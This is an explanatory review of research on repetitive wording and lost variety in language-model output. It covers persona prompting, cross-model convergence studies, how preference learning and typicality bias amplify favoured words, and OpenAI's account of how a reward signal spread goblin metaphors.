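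The researchers then grouped the sentences from 1,000 other human reviews of each book into clusters of similar remarks. One cluster, for example, is about how long a novelist takes to write each book. The researchers recorded which clusters also appeared in the generated reviews.

GPT-4.1 mini's ordinary reviews covered only 41% of the clusters, and its persona reviews covered 66%. For Gemini 2.5, personas raised coverage from 72% to 98%. For the OLMo models, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 helped more than personas did. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, covered more clusters than GPT-4.1 mini under all three conditions, so a stronger model's reviews don't necessarily cover more points.

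However, a cluster counts as covered even if only one generated review mentions it. Entropy measures how evenly the sentences were spread over the clusters. Reviews by people had an entropy of 5.02 bits, equivalent to an even spread over 32 clusters. Gemini 2.5's reviews had 3.85 bits without personas and 4.49 with them, equivalent to about 14 and 22 clusters. With personas, the reviews covered nearly every subject that readers had raised, but too many of their sentences were still about the common ones.

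The sentences within a cluster were also more alike when a model wrote them. Their average similarity was 0.30 for people and 0.68 for GPT-4.1 mini. High similarity within a cluster is close to what readers notice as a stock phrase, where different reviews make the same point in nearly the same way. With personas, GPT-4.1 mini's average fell to 0.46 and Gemini 2.5's fell from 0.51 to 0.30, the same as people's.

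Finally, Majer and colleagues sorted whole reviews into five groups by the combination of remarks in each. Human reviews of a book fell into 4.88 groups on average, while generated reviews fell into 1.38 to 2.52. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 with personas fell into only 1.64, despite their 98% coverage of remarks. Majer and colleagues conclude that the diversity of these reviews is superficial.

That may be too harsh, because some of the five groups may reflect length more than point of view. The study described each review by how many sentences it had in each cluster, so a review with two sentences differs from one with thirty even if the opinions are the same. Human reviews on Goodreads range from one line to several pages, and the study excluded only those under 20 characters.

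### Which topics become rarer

A diversity score doesn't show what has gone missing. In September 2026, Peter, Simperl and Devlin addressed this in *Narrowing the Horizon* by tracking individual topics in answers about climate change. They compared assistants with base models rather than with people. They asked models from eight open families for the best or most promising climate solution, using 64 versions of the question and 50 answers to each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

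Training after the base stage made some topics much more common and others rarer. The odds of renewable energy appearing in a large assistant's answer were about 45 times those for a small base model. At that ratio, a topic that appeared in 10% of the base model's answers would appear in 83% of the assistant's. Alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear power became rarer. In a smaller test on poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more common and landlord reform became rarer.

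Larger assistants gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same families. Four fast, inexpensive models that were current in early 2026, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku, gave more varied answers than the larger assistants, but no more varied than the small ones. They mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than the older models, and economic alternatives even less often. When they had to brainstorm before answering, renewable energy dominated their answers somewhat less, but they also mentioned clean transport less often.

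A question about the "best" solution is more likely to get similar answers than a request for a book review, so these shifts may differ in size for reviews. Peter and colleagues also note that assistants gave shorter answers than base models, which leaves less room for minor topics. Shorter answers could explain why economic alternatives became rarer, but not why renewable energy became more common.

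## Comparisons across many models and model generations

Comparing people with a handful of models can't show whether all models share the same stock phrases or each has its own. This matters to anyone who reads text from several assistants. If ten assistants all favour "gripping", a thousand reviews divided among them will be as repetitive as a thousand from one assistant. The reviews will be more varied if each assistant has a different favourite, even though each still repeats itself.

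### The same requests given to many models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and tested 25 models on 100 of them. Each model answered every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The study then used embeddings to measure how similar the answers to each request were. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair.

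Some of the wording was also identical. Asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". The request had not included the word "elevate". Asked for a motto for a page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models gave exactly the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". This match is less surprising because the models belong to the same family and the request had supplied "success" and "wealth", though not "empower".

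Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what we compare it with. Jiang and colleagues mention, only as a reference for the scale, that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the same data. They paired answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Most of the difference between 0.1 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and at a similar length.

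Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, while Jiang and colleagues report 61% for pairs of answers by a single model, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% mentioned weaving. One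 metaphor dominated, followed by a long list of rare ones. Time was also an unusually favourable example, since its answers were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Models clearly share the stock phrase "time is a river", but it is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Neither group of researchers has human answers to the same request. If 80% of people would also write about a river, the models have only learnt a human habit.

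### Similar content, different wording

Embeddings barely show whether models use the same phrases, so Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 25 measures. They used 279 requests from the same collection, after removing instructions such as "write in bullet points" that would have made the answers alike, and kept at least 30 answers from each model to each request. Fifteen of the models were fairly small open models from 2024 to 2026. The other three were inexpensive models that developers access online, including GPT-5.4 Nano.

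For each measure, Qiu and colleagues calculated the average distance between two answers to the same request by one model (D_within), between two answers to the same request by different models (D_between), and between random pairs from the whole collection (D_random). They combined these into a normalized similarity:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

N is 1 when answers by different models are as close together as answers by one model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs.

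| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of a stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

ROUGE-L, a relative of BLEU, measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. Qiu and colleagues conclude from the contrast between the embedding and wording scores that models say similar things in different words.

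Subtracting the distances in the BLEU row from one gives the overlap between answers, which is 0.163 for two answers by the same model, 0.061 for two answers by different models, and 0.008 for random pairs. Answers by different models therefore share much more wording than unrelated answers do, but less than half as much as answers by the same model. This suggests that models have some stock wording in common and that each also has its own. But BLEU gives "of the" and words from the request the same weight as "gripping", so it doesn't show which evaluative phrases the models share.

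Openings are the clearest example of a habit specific to one model. The last row of the table shows whether an answer begins with a stock phrase such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question". Two answers by the same model differ on this 7% of the time, compared with 32% for answers by different models, which is nearly the rate for random pairs. Whether an answer opens this way therefore depends mainly on the model and hardly at all on the request.

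The figure of 0.905 for embeddings should be read with more caution. Most random pairs are about different subjects, so their embedding distance is very large, which pushes N towards 1 for any writers who keep to the subject. A group of people might also score highly. In the raw distances, answers by two different models are 74% further apart than two answers by the same model, so the models are not interchangeable even in meaning. Qiu and colleagues recommend using N only to rank the measures, and they report the raw distances beside it.

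### Whether repetition is growing

Qiu and colleagues looked for trends over time in 15 of the 18 models, which come from five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite) with one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between answers by the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures. It fell on 17 of those, meaning that answers from newer models were more like other answers from the same model. The distance between different models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of those, so on most of the measures that changed, models became less alike.

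Each model can become more repetitive while the combined output of all models stays as varied as before. Suppose that in 2024 two models each call half of all films "gripping" and the other half "compelling". Any two reviews have a 50% chance of using the same word, whichever models wrote them. By 2026, the first model writes "gripping" 90% of the time and the second writes "compelling" 90% of the time. Two reviews by the same model now match 82% of the time, and two by different models match 18% of the time. Someone who reads equal numbers of reviews from both still finds that half of all pairs match. But a developer who creates every simulated user with the first model gets a much more repetitive set than in 2024.

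The separation between models is less general than the count of 14 measures out of 21 suggests, because several measures concern layout or overlap with each other. The largest increase, 169%, was in whether an answer ends with a formula such as "I hope this helps". Differences in vocabulary richness grew by 78%, but two models can have equally rich vocabularies and still use different words. The distances that measure shared wording most directly rose by only 3.2% for ROUGE-L and 1.2% for BLEU. Because BLEU distances are so close to their maximum of 1, a 1.2% increase reduces an overlap of roughly 0.06 by about 0.01, which is a larger relative change than the percentage suggests.

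Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They tested 69 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, on Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests and on the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. They obtained enough usable answers to analyse 68 models on one task and 67 on the other. They divided the releases into nine periods and, within each period, measured the embedding distance between answers by models from different providers.

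The distance fell on both tasks, from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last for the Alternate Uses Task, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the 100 requests. Some providers release many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period, and the trend was downward every time.

Both studies found that whole-answer embeddings of different models moved closer together, by 10% between 2024 and 2026 in Qiu and colleagues' data. Qiu and colleagues' evidence that models are growing apart comes from sentence matching, wording and style, which Patel and colleagues did not measure. The studies also covered different models. Most of those in Qiu and colleagues' trend analysis have 7 to 14 billion parameters, while Patel and colleagues included many commercial models and started a year earlier.

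A falling distance between models doesn't have to mean that their typical answers are converging. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine distance between two models' answers has two parts:

D_between = D_within + ½ × |c₁ − c₂|²

Here D_within is averaged over the two models, and c₁ and c₂ are the centres of their answers. In Qiu and colleagues' table, D_within is 0.101 and D_between is 0.176, so more than half of the distance between models comes from the scatter of each model's own answers. If every model repeated itself more but its centre stayed the same, the distance between models would still fall. Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model to each prompt, which is enough to estimate D_between but not to separate the scatter from the distance between centres. Qiu and colleagues found more repetition within models on most measures, which may explain some of the decline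 that Patel and colleagues report.

Longer responses could also explain the steeper decline on the Alternate Uses Task. Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as a single text. If newer models write longer lists, more of the obvious uses will appear in every list, and the lists will look more alike even if they contain just as many unusual uses. The researchers include response length among the factors that future work should check. They also interpret the trend as a sign that models are becoming less creative, but their measurements don't show this, because two models could both give more original answers than their predecessors and still be more similar to each other than those predecessors were.

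### Phrase variety in news and other prose

Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared news writing from two generations of models with *New York Times* articles from two years. They analysed the text with a formal grammar that identifies the construction of each sentence and assigns every word to a lexical type, a class of words that behave alike grammatically. The human articles changed little between the two years. The newer models used a narrower range of constructions than the older ones, and their variety of lexical types fell even more.

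The newer models in this comparison had instruction tuning and the older ones did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its training. The result fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that base models write more varied messages than their tuned versions. Lexical types are also broader than individual words, so a model could use only a few types and still choose many different adjectives, or use many types and call everything "gripping".

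Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, counted phrases in about eight million tokens each of human and generated text from a public collection. The generated text came from several models and a range of prompts. For sequences of one to four words, he divided the number of different sequences by the total number, as in a type-token ratio.

| Length of sequence | Generated text | Human text |
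|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Two words | 0.165 | 0.255 |
| Three words | 0.473 | 0.656 |
| Four words | 0.688 | 0.887 |

About 31% of the four-word sequences in the generated text had already occurred elsewhere in the collection, compared with 11% in the human text. Among the most frequent was "one of the most", which occurred 2,787 times in the generated text (about once every 2,900 tokens) and 870 times in the human text (about once every 9,200). The phrase is so general that a writer can follow it with almost any adjective and apply it to almost any subject.

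The two halves are the same size, so these ratios avoid the length problem that affects many vocabulary counts. The generated text was still more concentrated on its most common phrases after Massaro removed every sequence that occurred only once, so misspellings and rare names don't explain the difference. Subject matter is a bigger concern, because the human half is a random sample and Massaro describes no matching by topic or genre. If many of the generated texts answer the same prompts, they will repeat phrases that belong to those subjects, while the human sample may cover many more subjects. This would affect "one of the most" less than most phrases, because it isn't tied to a particular subject.

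Massaro also examined *The Inner Life of an AI*, a 2022 memoir that Forrest Xiao assembled from text by ChatGPT. In about 31,000 tokens, it contains "as an AI" 110 times and "despite these challenges" 16 times. *The Education of Henry Adams*, the American historian's memoir, is a demanding standard for an early chatbot. In an excerpt of similar length, its most frequent three-word sequence is "he could not", which occurs 22 times.

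### Research abstracts and the human baseline

In one comparison, the human texts were the most alike. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether readers trust generated abstracts, but they also measured how similar the abstracts were. They selected 150 machine-learning papers from October 2019 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was available. For each paper, they had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 write one abstract from the full text and another by rewriting the original abstract. They set the temperature to 0.5 and, in both prompts, asked for 150 to 200 words in short, direct sentences.

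The researchers then represented each abstract by its word counts, weighted by inverse document frequency, and averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of abstracts.

| Abstracts | Average similarity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.101 | 189 |
| Generated from the paper | 0.098 | 175 |
| Rewritten from the human abstract | 0.081 | 143 |

The differences are statistically significant, but the difference between human abstracts and abstracts generated from the paper is tiny. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that strong conventions in the field make human abstracts formulaic, and that a model introduces different words when it paraphrases. They mention an earlier study that also found more diversity in text written with a model's help.

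Length may account for part of the result, since longer texts have more opportunities to share words and the three sets have the same order in both columns of the table. The weighting also matters. Abstracts can score low on similarity and still use many stock phrases, because the measure gives little weight to widely used words, and stock phrases are made of such words. If a model put "novel approach" into all 150 abstracts, those two words would count for much less than a technical term that only two abstracts shared. The models did use "novel", "approach" and "demonstrate" more often than the human authors, who preferred words like "recent", "many" and "based".

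Even so, the result reasonably challenges the idea that generated text is always more uniform. The model worked from a different paper or abstract each time, which supplied the particulars that the film-request prompts lacked. The human authors also had much less freedom than the Reddit users who asked for films. A machine learning abstract has to state a problem, a method and a result in a limited space, and its authors have read hundreds of others that do the same.

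Genre can therefore change the result of a comparison even when the model stays the same. A set of generated texts may look uniform beside Reddit posts but fairly varied beside research abstracts. Mixing genres in the human sample can also change the result, because a collection of recipes, court reports and love letters will have more distinct phrases than any one of those genres. The *New York Times* articles are a much narrower sample, since they come from one newspaper with its own editors and style rules. Human baselines matched by task, like the film requests and the Goodreads reviews, avoid this problem.

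Human baselines are becoming harder to collect. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the open-ended prompts, but they suspected that a majority of the submissions were model-generated and did not use them. Texts from before late 2022 avoid this problem, which is why Akpinar and colleagues chose their papers from that period. But old texts exist in large numbers only for things people were already writing, such as abstracts and book reviews, so there is no archive of several hundred people's answers to a prompt asking for a metaphor about time.

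## How training creates favoured words

Training after the base stage narrows what a model writes, but that alone doesn't explain why the model overuses particular words, such as "delve" rather than "examine".

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, considered several possible reasons why ChatGPT-3.5 used 21 words, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses", more than human authors did. All 21 had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. The model was probably not just copying its training data, because the words were far rarer in research abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in its output. One popular theory was that the words came from human raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the words might be more common. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in a collection of regional varieties of English, though the collection has only about a million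 words for most varieties.

Their best clue came from comparing two versions of Llama 2. The base model predicted ChatGPT's abstracts about as well as human ones, but the chat version, which had also gone through fine-tuning and preference learning, predicted ChatGPT's clearly better.

### The same model before and after further training

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2, a small open model with three billion parameters. They gave each version the first half of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before language models were in wide use, and had it write the rest. Each version wrote over two million words. The table shows how often some of the words occurred per million words.

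| Word | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Nuanced" became more than eighty times as common, but the exact ratio is unreliable. The base model's rate of 0.6 per million means it used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words, so one more use would have changed the ratio a great deal. The ratio for "underscore" is more reliable because the base model used it about ten times. "Radar" made the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar, and only the tuned version used the word again in its continuation.

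The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it also used 813 of them more often than people did in the real second halves of the abstracts. "Nuanced" is general, since an author can call almost any finding nuanced, but none of the words with the largest increases is praise like "gripping".

Unlike the untuned version of Llama, the tuned one had supervised fine-tuning, training in the use of software tools and safety training, as well as preference learning. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has linked the first three to the overuse of words, so preference learning is the most plausible source. However, their comparison can't separate the effects of each stage, and other researchers who tested models after each stage found that supervised fine-tuning can also have a large effect.

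### What human raters chose

To test whether people prefer such words, Juzek and Ward had the tuned Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from a list of keywords. They threw out versions that contained notorious words such as "delve" and "realm", in case participants recognised them as signs of AI. They scored the remaining versions by how many words from their new list each contained, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one of similar length.

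AI companies often recruit raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward did the same. They paid 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to choose the version they preferred in each of 20 pairs. The participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

This figure excludes nearly half of the participants. Eleven people rated too few pairs, 158 failed checks that told them to click the left button, and 18 more answered too quickly to have read the abstracts. This left 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. Removing people who click at random makes sense because they would pull any real preference towards 50%. But people who rate answers for AI companies may also hurry, and Juzek and Ward suggest that a rater who skims unfamiliar text might take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the exclusions may have removed some of the people with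 the strongest preference.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied up to 20 of them and they all concern the same 30 pairs. Another model allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It also puts the preference at 52.4%, but the reported test compares that figure with zero instead of 50%, which would indicate no preference. The reported numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, while researchers usually want about two.

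Participants also did not favour "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. They chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" seemed to in their earlier study. Differences in sentence structure or tone between the two versions could also have affected the choices. The researchers found no clear pattern of such differences but could not rule them out.

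### How a slight preference grows

If the 52.4% preference is real, preference learning can greatly enlarge it despite its small size, and the standard mathematics shows by how much.

Developers usually begin this stage with a copy of the model called the reference model, often the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Training raises the probability of answers with a high reward, r(y), while a penalty discourages the new model from moving too far from the reference. In symbols, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

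Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting that into the first formula turns it into

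β log Z − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π*(y)]

The term β log Z is fixed, and the remaining sum is the divergence between π and π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so π* is the optimum. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). A small β makes the exponent large, so a small difference in reward can have a large effect on an answer's probability.

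The rewards usually come from people's choices between pairs of answers, through a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the 52.4% preference applied to a single phrase. The reward gap would be log(0.524 / 0.476), or 0.096. If β is 0.1, the odds of using the phrase are multiplied by exp(0.096 / 0.1), or about 2.6. A phrase that the reference model used in 10% of answers would then appear in about 22%. The table gives results for other values of β and for a stronger preference.

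| β | Raters choose the phrase 52.4% of the time | Raters choose the phrase 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 43% | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, a preference that Juzek and Ward could barely detect in 4,039 ratings would make the model use the phrase in almost every answer.

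Real training is unlikely to go that far. The participants compared whole abstracts that differed in many words, so each word can have only a small share of the 0.096. If ten words shared it equally, each would rise from 10% to about 11% at a β of 0.1. Developers may also stop training well before the optimum, and a scoring model trained on noisy choices may fail to learn such a weak preference.

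The increase in "nuanced" is hard to explain this way. By the same calculation, a phrase with a 46.6% preference would fall from 10% of answers to about 3%, yet Llama used "nuanced" far more after training than before. Perhaps the raters whose choices trained Llama liked the word more than these participants did, or perhaps it came from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning. We can't determine which from this experiment.

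### Why majority choices take over

Slocum and colleagues use the same optimum to argue that preference learning exaggerates majorities. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer, 20% prefer another, and the reference model is equally likely to give either. After training, the odds that the model gives the majority's answer are 4^(1/β) to 1, compared with 4 to 1 among raters. With β at 0.1, that is about a million to one, so the model almost never gives the minority's answer.

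Slocum and colleagues apply this to vocabulary as well. They say that even if raters hardly care which of two synonyms an answer contains, the optimal model would choose one of them nearly all the time, whereas a model that matched the raters' preferences would use both. Whether it does so depends on how the raters are split and on β. If they are split exactly evenly, the two synonyms stay equally common. If 52.4% prefer one, the model uses it 72% of the time at a β of 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time at 0.01.

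Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for this, which may seem odd, because without any penalty the optimal model would give only the answer with the highest reward. Their point is that the penalty does two jobs:

−β × divergence = β × (entropy of the new model) − β × (cross-entropy with the reference model)

The entropy term rewards variety, while the cross-entropy term keeps the new model close to text that is likely under the reference model. β controls both terms, so a developer who lowers it to let the model improve also lowers the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues propose giving each term its own weight.

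It is sometimes useful for a model to exaggerate a majority preference. In one preference dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers who used it attribute much of this to random error. If most raters choose the correct answer to a factual question, the model should give that answer every time. But if 60% of readers prefer "gripping" and 40% prefer "absorbing", neither group is wrong, and a model that always writes "gripping" removes a real difference in taste.

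### A preference for familiar wording

The calculation so far assumes that raters happen to like a certain phrase. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general cause called typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar wording even when quality is equal. The paper bases this idea on psychology findings such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have encountered often.

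They use a base model's probabilities as a measure of how typical a text is, and split the reward into two main parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the actual quality of the answer, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. To see the effect, we can put this reward into the formula for the optimum. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β,

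π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the reference model's probabilities, raised to a power greater than one. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1 / (1 + α/β), except that it applies to whole answers and training makes it permanent.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

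The four adjectives that could follow "The film was" can serve as an example if we treat each one as a complete and equally good answer. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which raises the probability of "gripping" from 63.7% to more than 99.9%, and "tense", "bleak" and "talky" almost disappear.

But this example probably exaggerates the effect for anything longer than a word. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from probabilities per token, while the formula for the optimum uses the probability of a whole answer. If "per token" means an average, as it usually does, changing one adjective in a 100-token review changes the average only a hundredth as much as the total. The exponent for such reviews would be 1 + 0.57 / (0.1 × 100), or about 1.06, and "gripping" would rise only from 64% to 66%. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that a bias exists than of how much collapse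 it causes.

Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or completeness, and a clumsy or garbled answer is both less probable and less helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text a model generates to be improbable is often defective. An apparent preference for familiar text may therefore partly be a reasonable dislike of bad writing. The same paper found that later training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed its preferences when it judged other text. This matters because developers now use models as well as people to compare answers.

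Typicality bias favours answers that were already the most likely, so it could easily turn a common word of praise into a nearly universal one. It is a poor explanation for "nuanced", which the base version of Llama hardly used. A word that starts out so rare needs some other advantage, such as being rewarded directly or appearing often in the example answers.

### Collapse before preference learning

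This mathematics concerns preference learning, but variety can disappear earlier in training. Some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, so researchers can measure how each stage affects variety.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for single words in 96 categories. When the prompt was "Name a tree", 95% of the answers were "oak". In an older survey of American students, only 31% named oak first. Parikh then asked three open models the same questions at each stage of their training. The table shows how often they gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

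| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 (32B) | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference in all three. Some of that difference comes from learning to answer, because a base model may continue "Name a tree" with something other than a tree. Parikh therefore looked at the probabilities that the base models assigned to about six leading answers per category. The eventual favourite already came first in 56% to 68% of categories. Fine-tuning did not increase this share, so the models mostly settled on answers they had already ranked highly.

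"Serendipity" is an exception. When Parikh asked the 105 models to "pick a word", it was the most common answer, at 46% of the total. The base version of OLMo 3.1 never gave it in 199 valid answers. It was the top answer after supervised fine-tuning, at 14%, but fell to 7% after preference learning and 2% after reinforcement learning. Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contained the word. In some of them, an imaginary random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh does not claim that these examples caused the habit.

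One-word answers leave no room for style, so they are only indirect evidence about reviews. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied longer answers from seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries and mathematics. The study compared the embeddings of 16 answers to each prompt.

The reasoning version of Olmo lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4% in preference learning, while the ordinary assistant lost 38% and then 23%. Both went through the same kinds of training, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The reasoning version learnt from answers by just two other models, while the assistant's examples came from more sources. The assistant started from the fine-tuned reasoning version, and the broader examples restored a median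 of 40% of the lost diversity, so fine-tuning can also add variety.

A third group of Olmo models was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and kept 93% of its diversity on average. But when another model compared their stories with the base model's, it rated theirs better only about half the time. It rated stories from the reasoning version and the assistant better than the base model's more than 97% of the time, so their loss of variety came with much better stories.

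In the reasoning version's stories, a score for the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models produce the same content in many different wordings. This is compatible with the idea that training creates stock phrases, because an average over all word sequences can rise even if a few phrases become more common. The starting score may also have been low because the base model fell into loops. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and base models may loop at low temperatures, as GPT-2 did.

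Preference learning seems to matter more for shared wording between models. Qiu and colleagues followed OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through the same training stages. The embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference learning and 0.164 after the final stage, and the overlap in wording increased as well. Habits such as stock openings and headings mostly appeared during supervised fine-tuning, then came to differ more between the two models. So preference learning could make two models praise a film in more similar words even if only one of them still begins with "Sure!"

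Other researchers attribute more of the loss of variety to preference learning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study by Liu, which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference learning reduced it. The results of Karouzos and colleagues suggest that such studies disagree because the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training examples as well as the method.

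These open models may also be poor stand-ins for commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a "not X, but Y" construction in Mandarin text. Commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for people. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times. Whatever makes commercial models overuse the construction was absent or much weaker in the open models, so studying the open models' training stages wouldn't reveal it.

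### The goblins

Commercial developers can inspect their own rewards, and OpenAI published what it found in one case. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, but these metaphors became more common in later models.

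ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and which instructed the model to be playful, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses.

The instructions to be playful explain only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the personality with a reward signal meant to encourage a nerdy style, which unintentionally favoured the words "goblin" and "gremlin". When staff compared the scores for answers to the same problem with and without these words, the answers with them scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

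The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions. As training continued, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same internal numbers for every prompt.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers often use a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a word that one model learnt from a reward can pass into the next model's training data. Staff found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an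 instruction against goblins to its coding tool.

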